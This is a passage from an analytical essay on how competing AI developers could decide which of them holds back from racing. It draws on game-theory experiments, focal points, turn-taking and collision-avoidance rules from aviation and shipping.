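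Nearly all of this evidence comes from two-player games. Moreno and Wooders (1998) studied three players and found that conversation before play led them to coordinate their choices. But the game was a form of matching pennies in which two players had identical interests against the third, and no device issued instructions. None of these experiments tests whether a named player will yield when yielding is useless unless two or three other named players also yield.

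## Naming by a visible difference or an established custom

A lottery needs somebody to run it. Players can sometimes do without a lottery because a difference they can all see, or a custom they all know, already picks out who should hold back. The difference need not affect anyone's payoff. In the running example with k = 1, the five developers could follow the rule that the one whose name comes first alphabetically holds back. Alphabetical order has nothing to do with safety, but the rule picks out one of the five pure equilibria, so it would work as long as all five knew it and expected one another to follow it.

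### How a difference becomes a rule

The underlying idea is the focal point, an outcome that players expect one another to choose because it stands out. The economist Thomas Schelling described it in 1960. He asked people in New Haven where and when they would meet somebody in New York City if the two hadn't arranged a place or time. More than half chose Grand Central Station, and almost everyone chose noon.

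Schelling thought that focal points could also settle conflicts. *Focal points in experimental bargaining games* explains that, in his view, a rational player would accept an outcome picked out by some arbitrary detail, even to that player's disadvantage, because everyone expects it and the player has no better choice. Developer A is in that position under the alphabet rule.

In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis used the same idea to explain customs. An outcome that people have reached before stands out for that reason alone. When people face the same problem repeatedly, they follow a regular pattern. Each person prefers to follow it because they expect the others to, although another pattern would also have worked. Lewis also required common knowledge: everyone knows the pattern, knows that the others know it, and so on. Without common knowledge, A might think the custom names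 the last developer in the alphabet while E thinks it names the first. Each would then wait for the other to yield, and all five would race.

Lewis mainly studied problems in which people's interests largely coincide, while the biologists John Maynard Smith and Geoffrey Parker studied open conflict. In 1976 they showed that animals could settle contests by the rule "owner stays, intruder retreats", even if owning the territory gave no advantage in a fight. Biologists call chicken the hawk–dove game. The version that Hargreaves-Heap and Varoufakis (2002) gave their subjects in *Some Experimental Evidence on the Evolution of Discrimination* shows why the rule is stable.

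| | Other holds back | Other races |
|---|---|---|
| **Player holds back** | 1, 1 | 0, 2 |
| **Player races** | 2, 0 | −2, −2 |

Suppose everyone else follows the rule and each player is the owner half the time. A player who follows it gets 2 as owner and 0 as intruder, an average of 1. One who always races averages 0, and one who always holds back averages 0.5. So nobody gains by abandoning the rule, and everyone does better than in the mixed equilibrium, where the average is 2/3.

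But the opposite rule, under which the owner retreats, passes the same test. The payoffs show that some rule based on ownership would be stable, but not which rule people would adopt. The economist Robert Sugden, who applied the argument to human property in 1986, thought possession made a good basis for a convention because it is hard to fake and people can usually see who has a thing.

### Red players and blue players

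Hargreaves-Heap and Varoufakis tested whether a meaningless label would be enough to designate who yields. In 24 sessions, an instructor shuffled red and blue cards in full view and had each subject draw one. The subjects then played against changing opponents whose colour they could see. The instructions did not mention colours.

Sixteen of these sessions began with 32 rounds of the game above. In 15 of them, players of one colour ended up racing and players of the other holding back when the two colours met. This pattern took about half of the rounds to develop, on average. Blue had the advantage in nine sessions and red in six, as one would expect if chance decided which colour raced.

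The labels made clashes less common. In the 15 sessions, both players raced in 14% of the meetings between players of different colours, including those before the convention had settled. In sessions where players played the same game first but had no colours, both raced 29% of the time.

The frequencies that Hargreaves-Heap and Varoufakis report imply that players with the favoured colour earned about 94 Australian cents per meeting between colours, while players with the other colour earned about 22.

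The disadvantage also persisted when the game changed. For another 32 rounds, the subjects had a third option, which paid each player 3 if both chose it. Both choosing it was not an equilibrium, because either player could get 4 by racing instead. The same colour kept its advantage in all 15 sessions.

In the last 11 rounds, 81% of meetings between the colours still ended with one player racing and the other holding back. Both players chose the cooperative option in 90% of meetings between two disadvantaged players, but in only 4% of meetings between two favoured players, where both raced 51% of the time. Hargreaves-Heap and Varoufakis suggest that the favoured players had come to feel entitled to more, in line with Sugden's view that people start to regard an established convention as fair. They admit that other explanations are possible.

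Eight other colour sessions started with the cooperative option available, and only one formed a convention in that first game. Four of the eight formed one when they moved on to ordinary chicken. A group's earlier play seems to affect whether its players will divide along a label.

### Why the same player keeps yielding

Suppose the five developers face the same decision ten times and use the alphabet rule each time. A ends with 60 and each of the others with 100. If they drew lots each time instead, each developer would expect a total of 92. A has good reason to resent the rule but no reason to break it on any single occasion, since racing would reduce its payoff from 6 to 0.

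A might still race once to force a change. It would lose 6 by doing so, but if another developer yielded in its place from then on, A would gain 4 each time and be ahead after two more decisions. A can only try this if the group can survive a disaster. Otherwise, it has to accept the rule.

Laboratory groups can fall into such an arrangement without any label. In *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, Oprea, Henwood and Friedman (2010) had subjects play hawk–dove in continuous time. Play settled close to the mixed equilibrium when they matched everyone within one population, but moved towards a very unequal pure equilibrium when they split the same players into two populations and matched across them.

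A real difference in costs can have the same effect. Przepiorka (2021) describes repeated three-player volunteer's dilemmas in which identical players learned to take turns. When one player had a lower cost, that player ended up volunteering alone and earning less than the others.

### Unequal costs and endowments

Many of the differences that developers could use do affect payoffs. If one developer can hold back at a lower cost than the rest, naming that developer also saves the group money. In the mixed equilibrium, however, the player with the higher cost holds back more often, as Diekmann (1993) showed in *Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game*. Suppose two players each get 100 if either holds back, and holding back costs one of them 10 and the other 50. The low-cost player will randomise only if the other races 10% of the time, and the high-cost player only if the low-cost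 one races 50% of the time. The high-cost player therefore holds back 90% of the time and the low-cost player 50%. In Diekmann's illustration, three bystanders see somebody drowning and only one can swim, but the other two are expected to jump in.

Diekmann put such games to 328 students, each of whom made one choice. Kawagoe, Matsubae and colleagues (2019), in *Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game*, reanalysed his data and ran their own experiment with real pairs and trios, also varying the benefits. The table gives results from both studies for groups with one low-cost player.

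| Experiment | Low-cost player: cost, benefit | High-cost player: cost, benefit | Low-cost players who held back | High-cost players who held back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diekmann, pairs | 40, 100 | 50, 100 | 67% | 45% |
| Diekmann, pairs | 10, 100 | 50, 100 | 95% | 19% |
| Diekmann, pairs | 20, 100 | 80, 100 | 84% | 7% |
| Diekmann, groups of five | 40, 100 | 50, 100 | 30% | 56% |
| Kawagoe and colleagues, pairs | 200, 600 | 400, 600 | 87% | 13% |
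| Kawagoe and colleagues, pairs | 200, 600 | 400, 1,000 | 80% | 40% |
| Kawagoe and colleagues, pairs | 200, 350 | 400, 600 | 33% | 47% |
| Kawagoe and colleagues, trios | 200, 1,000 | 400, 1,000 | 75% | 38% |
| Kawagoe and colleagues, trios | 200, 1,000 | 400, 1,800 | 33% | 54% |
| Kawagoe and colleagues, trios | 200, 600 | 400, 1,000 | 33% | 46% |

In pairs with equal benefits, the player with the lower cost usually held back, as Schelling would have predicted, and did so more reliably when the difference in cost was large. The result reversed in Diekmann's groups of five. At those rates, a group would have no volunteer only about 3% of the time but would average 2.5 volunteers when one was enough, so the low-cost player was not standing out.

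Kawagoe and colleagues' results suggest that a visible difference can also fail when a second difference points to the other player. Where benefits were equal, the low-cost player also had the larger net gain from holding back, so both comparisons pointed to the same person. In their other four treatments, the high-cost player had the larger net gain. Each player could then think the other should hold back, the low-cost player because the other had more to gain, and the high-cost player because the other had the lower cost. In the pairs with benefits of 350 and 600, both players raced 40% of the time.

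This explanation is only an inference from the pattern, and it fits one treatment badly, where 80% of the low-cost players still held back. Kawagoe and colleagues got the best fit from a model in which players tend towards the better choice but often make mistakes.

Larger groups seem to overcome the problem with experience. In *Heterogeneous groups overcome the diffusion of responsibility problem in social norm enforcement*, Przepiorka and Diekmann (2018) had 252 subjects play 30 rounds in which one player could steal from either two or five others. Any victim could recover everyone's 50 units by acting alone, which cost one of the victims 25 units and any other victim 35. Groups came to rely on the victim with the lower cost. At first, that victim acted less often in groups with five victims, but the rate rose to match that in groups with two. The subjects changed roles and partners every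 round, so they were learning a general custom rather than the habits of particular people.

Wealth, like cost, can indicate who should yield. Cherry, Cotten and Kroll (2013) found that groups with unequal endowments could coordinate by leaving the sacrifice to a better-endowed member. Moral beliefs may strengthen such a custom. Guarnieri and Spadoni (2024) found that people in games of this kind often acted on their personal beliefs and on what they expected others to do, instead of maximising their payoffs.

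All of this depends on players knowing one another's costs. The experimenters told their subjects what holding back would cost each player, but a developer's cost is largely private. Any developer that expects the group to name the one with the lowest cost also has a reason to exaggerate its own.

### A suggestion from someone with no power to punish

If the players disagree about which difference matters, somebody else can point to one. Schelling's example was a bystander who starts directing traffic when the lights have failed. The bystander cannot fine anyone, but drivers tend to obey because each expects the others to.

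In *A Focal Point Theory of Expressive Law* (2000), McAdams argued that law works partly in this way. People may obey a law because they fear punishment or accept the lawmaker's authority, but also because the law has publicly picked out one outcome and each person expects the others to act on it. Suppose two neighbours dispute a strip of land and would both rather lose it than fight. A law that awards it to one of them can end the dispute without a penalty, because the other now expects the winner to resist. The theory does not apply if either neighbour would rather fight than give way.

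McAdams and Nadler (2003), in *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance*, tried this with 103 students, 95 of whom played a hawk–dove game for about nine rounds, with a new opponent each time. If one player raced and the other held back, the one who raced won $2 and the other got nothing. If both held back, each got $1, and if both raced, each lost $1. Some groups played without help. Others first saw a spinner land on one of the two pure equilibria, or saw a fellow student, the "leader", write one on the blackboard. The instructions said players were free to ignore the message.

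| Source of the message | Choices that matched it |
|---|---|
| None (compared with the message that other groups saw) | 51% |
| Spinner | 65% |
| Leader chosen at random | 74% |
| Leader chosen by a quiz on recent election results | 76% |

The spinner, in effect a public lottery, raised compliance by 14 percentage points. A human source raised it by about ten more, although only the quiz winner's advantage over the spinner was statistically significant. Afterwards, the students rated racing against the message as much less fair than racing in line with it, so they seem to have taken the message as a kind of permission for the favoured player to race.

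The effect was real but too weak to rely on to prevent a disaster. If the two players had decided independently, both would have followed the message only about 58% of the time, even when it came from the quiz winner.

Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) give a stronger reason for caution in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*. They report that when players earned the same wherever they coordinated, they often succeeded by choosing the option with the most prominent label. When the payoffs were even slightly unequal, so that players preferred different outcomes, the labels lost much of their effect and coordination often failed. The inequality in chicken is larger, since a developer who is named in the running example loses 4 out of a possible 10.

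The colour experiment shows that labels can work despite a conflict of that size, but its players had many rounds to learn who would yield. McAdams and Nadler's players had a public message naming each player's action. Developers who face a single decision and have only a prominent difference to guide them would be more like the subjects for whom labels failed.

Unequal payoffs can make coordination easier. In *Beyond Hawks and Doves*, another hawk–dove experiment, one group was stronger than the other from the start. The weaker group had less to lose from a clash, and some equilibria became fairer than others, which made them more attractive to players who disliked inequality. For a designator, the useful differences are those that make one outcome look reasonable to the player who has to yield.

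### Choosing a trait for AI developers

AI developers differ in many visible ways, and several of these differences could be used to designate the one that holds back. The invented figures below give the five developers in the running example different characteristics without changing their payoffs.

| Developer | Capability rank | AI chips | Last serious incident | Home country | Trait that names it |
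|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1st | 400,000 | 14 months ago | X | Furthest ahead |
| B | 2nd | 600,000 | 20 months ago | X | Most computing power |
| C | 3rd | 300,000 | 2 months ago | X | Latest serious incident |
| D | 4th | 250,000 | 9 months ago | Y | Home country (the only one outside X) |
| E | 5th | 150,000 | 11 months ago | X | Furthest behind |

With k = 1, any of these traits would produce a stable outcome if all five developers accepted it. But under each trait a different developer would yield, getting 6 instead of the 10 it would get under any of the other four. Choosing a trait therefore means choosing among the same five equilibria.

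Each developer would also have a reasonable argument against being the one to yield. A could say that outsiders can count chips but cannot agree on who is ahead. B could answer that chips used to serve customers create little danger. C could warn that naming developers for their incidents will lead them to hide incidents. D could say that nationality does not indicate how safe a developer is, and E could say that stopping the slowest developer protects nobody. Some of these arguments are good, and E's would be decisive if only the leader's restraint affected the risk. But the other developers cannot easily tell whether a developer is making an argument because it is true or because it is convenient.

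Agreement is easier before anyone knows who will have the trait. Suppose the rule is that the next developer to have a serious incident must hold back, and all five think they are equally likely to be that developer. Each then expects 9.2, the same as under an even lottery. None of them would be as impartial about a rule based on the last incident, because they all know that C had it.

A developer may also try to lose the trait. Avoiding designation is worth 4, so B would gain by shedding just over 200,000 chips if doing so lowered its payoff by less than 4. A would then have the most chips. A legal threshold for computing power could create a similar incentive. C would have reason to conceal its next incident or dispute that it was serious.

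Home country is much harder to change or conceal, so it is a more dependable signal. It is also the trait most like a red or blue card, because D could be told to yield every time, whatever it did to become safer. A designator who chooses a trait that developers cannot manipulate may therefore leave the named developer with no way to stop being named.

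## Making the rule give one answer among three or more players

Developers that agree on a trait may still find that it fits too many of them, or none. Most everyday yielding rules compare two parties at a time, and a rule that works for every pair can fail for a group. For example, when cars reach a four-way stop together, each driver should yield to the car on the right. This works for two cars on adjacent roads, but when there is a car on each of the four roads, every driver has a car on the right, so all four wait.

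The drivers lose a few seconds before one of them waves another through. A rule that told all five developers in the running example to hold back would cause more trouble. With k = 1, each would gain by racing while the others obeyed, so they would again have to guess who would yield.

### Ships with two duties at once

The International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea also decide who yields one pair at a time. When two powered vessels are crossing and might collide, Rule 15 requires the one that has the other on its starboard (right) side to give way. Rule 17 requires the other, called the stand-on vessel, to keep its course and speed.

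*Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues, 2026) shows how a third ship can make the navigation rules conflict. One ship must hold its course because a second is overtaking it, but must also turn to starboard because a third is crossing its path. The regulations put avoiding a collision above the rules for particular encounters, but they don't specify which of those rules a ship should break when two conflict.

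Rule 2 leaves that to the crew's judgement. It allows a departure from the rules when necessary "to avoid immediate danger", and holds the crew responsible for neglecting any precaution that good seamanship requires. The ship in the middle therefore cannot excuse a collision by citing its conflicting duties. It would probably do best to turn early and clearly, since the overtaking ship must keep clear anyway. But Austin notes in *Professional Mariner* that a departure under Rule 2(b) needs both special circumstances and immediate danger, which makes an early departure harder to justify.

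Ships can also agree on a manoeuvre by radio, but a court may still hold them to the rules. *With Eyes Open into the Jaws of Death* (Bozzi, 2024) describes a 2020 collision off Tianjin between *MSC Apollo*, which was entering the port, and *FMG Sydney*, which was leaving. From 12 minutes before the collision, the crossing rules required *Apollo* to keep clear. *Apollo*'s crew was also arranging how to pass two other ships, and misunderstood one of them. In the last few minutes, the crew told *Sydney* to pass starboard to starboard, but *Sydney*'s master refused. *Apollo*'s side later argued that agreeing would have prevented the collision. The court held that *Sydney* had no duty to agree, because the rules barred *Apollo* from passing in front of it and an agreement between the crews could not override them.

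Developers could have the same problem after a designation. If A and B privately agreed to swap roles but understood the deal differently, both might race while the other three relied on the published designation.

### What the rule has to settle

A rule will always give one answer if it puts all the players in a single order, breaks any ties, and sets how many from one end must yield. The alphabet rule does all of this. "The more advanced developer yields" doesn't set how many must yield, even if everyone agrees that the order from most to least advanced is A, B, C, D, E. Applied pair by pair, it requires the first four to yield, because each is more advanced than at least one other developer. Under "the single most advanced developer yields", only A must yield.

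If k is certain, the designator doesn't need a full order. It only needs to determine which developers must yield, so with k = 1 a tie for fourth place is harmless. A full order is still useful because it shows who must yield next if k turns out to be larger.

Settling each pair separately is a poor way to rank the players. Five developers form ten pairs. If a coin toss decided each pair, one developer would beat all the others about 31% of the time, and all ten results would fit a single ranking about 12% of the time.

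Aviation has a simple way to break ties. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which can instruct the crew to climb or descend. When two aircraft get too close, the unit on one selects a direction and signals the other to take the opposite one. Occasionally both units pick the same direction at the same moment. They then compare the fixed addresses that identify the two aircraft, and the unit with the higher address reverses its choice.

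Aircraft addresses work well because no two are the same and pilots seldom mind whether they go up or down. Developers would mind being ranked by a fixed number, since the same developer would have to yield in every tie with a given rival and would lose 4 each time. An arbitrary tie-break can also have technical drawbacks. Eurocontrol's *SIR Final Report* (2004) explains that a proposed improvement to how TCAS reverses its instructions could help in only half of one class of cases, because the aircraft with the lower address chooses the direction.

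With three or more aircraft, comparing addresses is not enough. TCAS then looks for one instruction that will separate an aircraft from all the others, which can be to fly level. Sometimes the best available instruction leaves a smaller margin than usual.

### Three measures and no answer

This example uses the invented figures for the five developers from the discussion of traits, except that A has 280,000 AI chips instead of 400,000. The rule is that the more advanced developer yields. The designator decides which developer in each pair is more advanced by a majority of three measures: capability, computing power and incident record, where a more recent serious incident counts as a sign of dangerous capability. A, B and C come out ahead of D and E. The order among the top three is A-B-C on capability, B-C-A on computing power and C-A-B on incidents.

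| Pair | Ahead on capability | Ahead on computing power | Ahead on incidents | More advanced by majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | B | A | A |
| B and C | B | B | C | B |
| C and A | A | C | C | C |

When several measures are combined by majority, A can be more advanced than B, B more advanced than C, and C more advanced than A, even though each measure ranks the players consistently. Voting theorists call this a Condorcet cycle. No player is ahead of both the others, so with k = 1 the rule designates nobody.

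Every developer in the cycle can now point to another that should yield first. If D and E race and the other three randomise, disaster happens about a quarter of the time, as in the three-developer game. With k = 3, the cycle would not matter, because the rule would name all three.

If the designator used a single measure, the developers would argue over which one, and so again over who should yield, because A would have to yield based on capability, B based on computing power and C based on the incident record. They may also dispute the measure itself, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done over perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Using a single measure also leaves out any information about the danger that the other two would have provided.

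Fixed weights use all three measures. Suppose a developer gets two points for coming first on a measure and one for coming second. With equal weights, A, B and C tie on three points each. If capability counts for 40% and the others for 30% each, A yields. If computing power gets the 40% instead, B yields, and if incidents get it, C yields. Lercher and colleagues raise this kind of objection to weights. They argue that changing even one can alter behaviour in ways that are hard to predict and audit.

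Scores based on ranks also depend on who else is in the comparison. If all five developers are included, with equal weights and four points for first place down to none for last, C gets 9 points and A and B get 7 each. C leads only because D and E have had more recent incidents than A and B, which pushes A and B down the incident ranking.

The designator could avoid weighting the measures by ranking them, for example by comparing developers on capability and looking at computing power only if they tied. Lercher and colleagues think that requiring a complete ranking of legal duties places a heavy burden on regulators. Their method for ships ranks only some duties and uses planning software to find stable combinations of routes. In seven test encounters with up to four vessels, they showed that each broken rule was either impossible to keep or in conflict with another rule that did not rank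 below it. But a partial ranking that left A, B and C unranked would not determine which of them should hold back.

A lottery among the three would settle who yields, and each would expect a payoff of 10 − 4/3 ≈ 8.7 before the draw. But it rewards a developer for creating a cycle. With its original 400,000 chips, A was ahead of every rival by majority and would have been the only developer named to yield, with a payoff of 6. By giving up 120,000 chips, A gains about 2.7 on average, minus the chips' value to it, while B and C each lose about 1.3. A designator that plans to use lotteries for ties should therefore fix the date for measuring chips before it announces the rule.

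### Two instructions over Überlingen

A rule that gives one answer can still fail if another source gives a different one. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet were flying at about 36,000 feet on crossing paths near Überlingen in southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was responsible for both. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigation agency, the BFU, reconstructs what happened.

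| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS alerts both crews to nearby traffic |
| 21:34:49 | The controller tells the Tupolev's crew to descend |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS issues a "climb" instruction on the Tupolev and a "descend" instruction on the Boeing; both aircraft descend |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the instruction, and the Tupolev's crew acknowledges it |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew reports its descent, but the controller is dealing with a third aircraft and misses the message |
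| 21:35:24 | TCAS issues an "increase climb" instruction on the Tupolev |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board |

The Tupolev's copilot said twice that TCAS was calling for a climb. The first time, the pilot in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. Either instruction alone would probably have prevented the collision. If the Boeing had stayed level, for example, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it.

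The BFU found two immediate causes: the controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev's crew kept descending against the TCAS instruction. It also blamed the air navigation company for tolerating a single controller on duty at night, and found the rules on TCAS incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's operations manual prohibited manoeuvres against TCAS but described air traffic control as the main means of avoiding collisions.

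The crews also came from systems with different priorities. According to FlightGlobal, Russian procedure before the collision put the controller first, while European procedure put TCAS first. Training guidance from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, had favoured TCAS since 1997. ICAO (2002) reminded governments of this in a letter after the crash, but BFU judged ICAO's main operating documents much less clear. So a rule of precedence existed, but it was not common knowledge, which Lewis thought a convention needed.

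The order of the instructions also mattered. The BFU believed the Tupolev's crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not already told them to descend. It therefore recommended that pilots follow TCAS whether a contrary instruction came before, during or after the TCAS advisory.

ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003) describes how a near-collision over Japan in 2001, in which a crew had also manoeuvred against TCAS, prompted the agency to tighten its procedures from November 2003. The version published by the British regulator, the CAA, in *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* requires pilots to follow a TCAS instruction even if it conflicts with the controller's, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a pilot reports such an instruction, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's flight path until the pilot reports being clear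 of the conflict.

Stall, windshear and ground-proximity warnings rank above TCAS. The controller remains in charge until TCAS issues an instruction to manoeuvre, and *ACAS Bulletin 22* criticises pilots who ignored their controllers after only a traffic alert.

### When several bodies name developers

Suppose a regulator tells developer A to hold back while an international summit tells B to hold back, and each body tells the other four developers that they may race. C, D and E race in either case, so the payoffs to A and B depend on which body each follows.

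| | B follows the summit | B follows the regulator |
|---|---|---|
| **A follows the regulator** | 6, 6 (both hold back) | 6, 10 (only A holds back) |
| **A follows the summit** | 10, 6 (only B holds back) | 0, 0 (both race) |

These are the payoffs of the original two-player game. Because the regulator and the summit disagree, A and B are back in chicken, except that each now chooses which body to obey instead of whether to hold back. The pilots over Überlingen had nothing to gain from descending rather than climbing, and honest confusion was enough to cause the collision. A and B, by contrast, would each have a reason to prefer the body that named the other to hold back.

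When k = 2, two bodies can also fail by naming the same developer. If each is supposed to name one of the two who yield and both name A, only A yields, so A loses 4 and the disaster still happens.

The bodies therefore need to decide which of them takes precedence before either names anyone, and to tell every developer. ICAO ranks TCAS above the controller because TCAS gives two equipped aircraft complementary instructions, while a controller may not know that TCAS has issued any. By the same reasoning, a body that can name any of the five developers should outrank a regulator in country X, which has no authority over D.

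Giving each body its own developers would reduce the overlap, but conflicts could still arise at the boundary. David Learmount describes a near miss between an Airbus and a Boeing under two control units, one for the airspace below 28,500 feet and one for that above. After a coordination error, a controller cleared the Airbus to climb. The Boeing's pilot then followed a controller's instruction to climb instead of the TCAS instruction to descend, and the aircraft passed 400 feet apart vertically and half a kilometre horizontally.

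The bodies also have to agree on when the lower-ranked one takes over again. Under the aviation rule, the controller becomes responsible for separating the aircraft once the crew reports returning to its cleared path and the controller acknowledges this. If a summit's designation expired without a similar handover, the regulator might wait for the summit to renew it, and meanwhile no developer would be under instruction to hold back.

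## Taking turns

A clear rule may pick the same player every time, as the alphabet rule always picks A. If the five developers in the running example take turns over ten decisions instead, each holds back twice and ends with 92. Drawing lots for every decision gives the same average, but one or two developers may end up doing most of the holding back. In five draws, the chance that each developer is drawn exactly once is under 4%.

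### Following a schedule without a threat

With k = 1, a rotation is a series of asymmetric pure equilibria. Only A holds back in the first round, only B in the second, and so on back to A. In every round, the developer whose turn it is is pivotal and does best to hold back, while the other four do best to race.

As long as a developer expects the others to follow the schedule, its best choice does not depend on earlier rounds or on whether another will follow. Even in a round that everyone knows is the last, the developer whose turn it is to hold back does best to do so. *The Courtesy Game* (Heinrich, Meemann and colleagues, 2025) credits Bhaskar (2000) with showing that alternation can sustain efficient cooperation in repeated chicken.

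When two must hold back, the developers can rotate pairs: A and B, C and D, E and A, B and C, then D and E. Each holds back in two rounds out of five and averages 8.4 a round. As with a lottery, each member of a pair must believe the other is at least 40% likely to comply.

A schedule needs more support if the player whose turn it is to yield could do better by refusing. *Learning, Teaching, and Turn Taking in the Repeated Assignment Game* (Cason, Lau and Mui, 2012) studies two fishermen who choose between a good spot and a bad one, and split the catch if they choose the same spot. In one version the good spot is worth 120 and the bad one 20. A fisherman due to take the bad spot would get 60 by sharing the good one, so he takes the bad spot only if refusing would end the turn-taking and he gives the next round at least two thirds of the weight he gives the present one. In chicken, he would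 yield on his turn even if he gave the future no weight, because refusing would leave him worse off in that same round.

This kind of threat can make rotation work even where the loser of a single draw would refuse to hold back. Suppose holding back costs 12, so that a developer gets −2 on its own turn, compared with 0 from racing. If refusing would end the rotation, the developer would give up 10 in each of the next four rounds. Following the schedule is then worthwhile if the chance of another round is always above about 17%.

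### The cost of going first

Rotation spreads the burden evenly only if it lasts. Suppose each round has an 80% chance of leading to another, which makes five rounds on average. A is certain to have a turn, but E's first turn comes only 41% of the time. The developer in position j has an expected total cost of

4 × 0.8^(j−1) / (1 − 0.8⁵),

where the division by 1 − 0.8⁵ adds in its turns in later cycles. The first in line bears about 5.9 and the last about 2.4.

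| Chance of another round | Average number of rounds | Expected cost, first in line | Third in line | Last in line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4.1 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 80% | 5 | 5.9 | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| 95% | 20 | 17.7 | 16.0 | 14.4 |

The developers therefore have to settle the order before they start, and they disagree about it for the same reason they disagreed about who should yield. At 80%, going first instead of last costs 3.5, nearly as much as being named in a single round. Drawing lots for the order gives each developer an expected cost of 4. Reversing the order after every cycle, so that E takes two turns in a row and then A does, cuts the gap between first and last to about 1.8. The others could also pay A to go first.

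Once the order is settled, a developer has less reason to revolt against a rotation than against a permanent designation. Under the alphabet rule, A would lose 6 by racing once to make another developer take over permanently, but it could expect to save 16 in later rounds. In a rotation, escaping its later turns would save A only about 2, so even a successful revolt would leave it worse off.

### Equal and unequal costs in the laboratory

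Players often start taking turns without instruction if their costs are equal. In *Take one for the team!*, Diekmann and Przepiorka (2016) had groups of three play a repeated volunteer's dilemma. In some conditions, players kept the same partners for 48 to 56 rounds. Each member got 80 whenever somebody volunteered, and volunteering cost 50. In some groups, one member's cost was only 30 or 10.

Heinrich and colleagues report that half of the observations in the equal-cost groups belonged to a turn-taking cycle. In the unequal groups, the member with the lowest cost did most of the volunteering.

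*The emergence of conventions in the repeated volunteer's dilemma* (Przepiorka, Bouman and de Kwaadsteniet, 2021) tested which feature of the low-cost member made the difference. In the experiment, 144 groups of three played about 50 rounds each, again with a benefit of 80 and a usual cost of 50. In some groups, one member had a cost of 30 or 60. In others, the costs were equal, but one member's decision appeared on screen in pink and the others' in blue. The table shows the share of rounds that belonged to a pattern lasting at least three rounds.

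| Who stood out | All three took turns | The member who stood out volunteered alone |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34% | – |
| Low-cost member, same person throughout | 7% | 30% |
| Low-cost member, redrawn every round | 1% | 54% |
| Pink member, same person throughout | 42% | 0% |
| Pink member, redrawn every round | 25% | 18% |
| High-cost member, same person throughout | 32% | 1% |
| High-cost member, redrawn every round | 27% | 2% |

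Giving one player a lower cost of volunteering was enough to make that player the regular volunteer, but marking a player with a colour was not. The lower cost worked especially well when the role moved between players, which evened out the burden over time. Redrawing the pink role gave groups a free public lottery in every round, but they seldom used it. The instructions explained that the colour would move but did not tell the pink player to volunteer, and Przepiorka and colleagues suspect that the random changes confused people more than they helped.

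*It's Your Turn*, by Riyanto and Roy (2017), tests rotation when two players must hold back. Groups of three stayed together for 30 rounds. Each member could give up a token worth 50, and everyone got 100 if enough members did so. Members had a minute to decide, saw one another's contributions as they happened, and could see how often each had contributed before. Perfect turn-taking emerged in 9 of 13 groups when one contributor was enough, and in 8 of 13 under the harder schedule that needed two.

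In other groups, the tokens had different values, redrawn every round. When everyone could see the values, only one of 27 groups took turns. In more than 90% of the rounds with the right number of contributors, the contributors were the members with the least valuable tokens. These groups got the benefit about as often as those that took turns. When members knew only their own token's value, groups still very rarely took turns. Those that needed two contributors succeeded in 78% of rounds, compared with 91% when everyone could see the values, but the difference was not statistically significant.

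Results for pairs are similar but less consistent. *The infinitely repeated volunteer's dilemma* (Kloosterman and Mago, 2023) found that turn-taking dominated when both players had the same cost of volunteering. When one player's cost was always higher, pairs behaved in many different ways. When the higher cost was assigned at random each round, the player with the lower cost was more likely to volunteer, but coordination was still imperfect.

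Equal payoffs may not be enough if players don't know the payoffs are equal. In the repeated chicken experiment by Friedman and colleagues, subjects who could not see their partners' payoffs mostly ended up with the same player yielding every time.

Experiments have given mixed results on whether selfish players are worse at taking turns. Riyanto and Roy identified free-riders by their behaviour in an earlier game. Among groups with equal token values, 85% of those without a free-rider took turns, compared with 46% of those with at least one. In the first experiment by Przepiorka and colleagues, however, equal-cost groups that cared more about other people's payoffs took turns less. Their members volunteered at the same time more often, which wasted effort and interrupted the pattern. The second experiment did not clearly confirm this.

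Unequal costs break up a rotation. Suppose A's cost falls to 2 while the others' stays at 4. Equal turns then cost the group 3.6 a round on average, but if A always holds back, the cost is 2. The other four gain and A loses, getting 8 a round instead of 9.6. One compromise is a six-round schedule in which A holds back twice and each of the others once. Every developer then bears a cost of 4 per cycle, and the group's average cost is about 3.3 a round. But the schedule would depend on reported costs, which each developer has reason to exaggerate.

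### How players find the pattern

Taking turns is harder to learn than having the same player always yield, because players have to adopt the same plan but start it in different rounds. *The Role of Reinforcement Learning in the Emergence of Conventions* (Nunner, Przepiorka and Janssen, 2022) simulated groups of three learners playing Diekmann and Przepiorka's game. Each learner tracked its payoffs from each option and usually chose the option that had done best so far.

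Learners that made a new choice every round, remembering only their own last two choices, closely reproduced the unequal-cost result. The low-cost learner ended up volunteering alone. When costs were equal, they rarely found a three-way rotation.

Other simulated learners chose a plan for several rounds, such as waiting two rounds and then volunteering. They learned to take turns when costs were equal but fitted the unequal-cost data less well, and no single version closely matched both sets of data. Some simulated groups needed up to 100 rounds to settle, longer than the human groups played. People may therefore have been doing more than repeating whatever had earned them the most.

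A player can make the first sacrifice and hope that the other understands. In the fishing game that Cason and colleagues studied, 192 students each played with seven partners in succession. The pairs that took turns most often began with one player taking the bad spot in the first round and the other taking it in the second. Subjects who had already taken turns with somebody else were more likely to make the first sacrifice with a new partner who had not. Experience also mattered more than the payoffs. Inexperienced pairs took turns less often when the two spots differed more in value, but this difference disappeared among experienced pairs.

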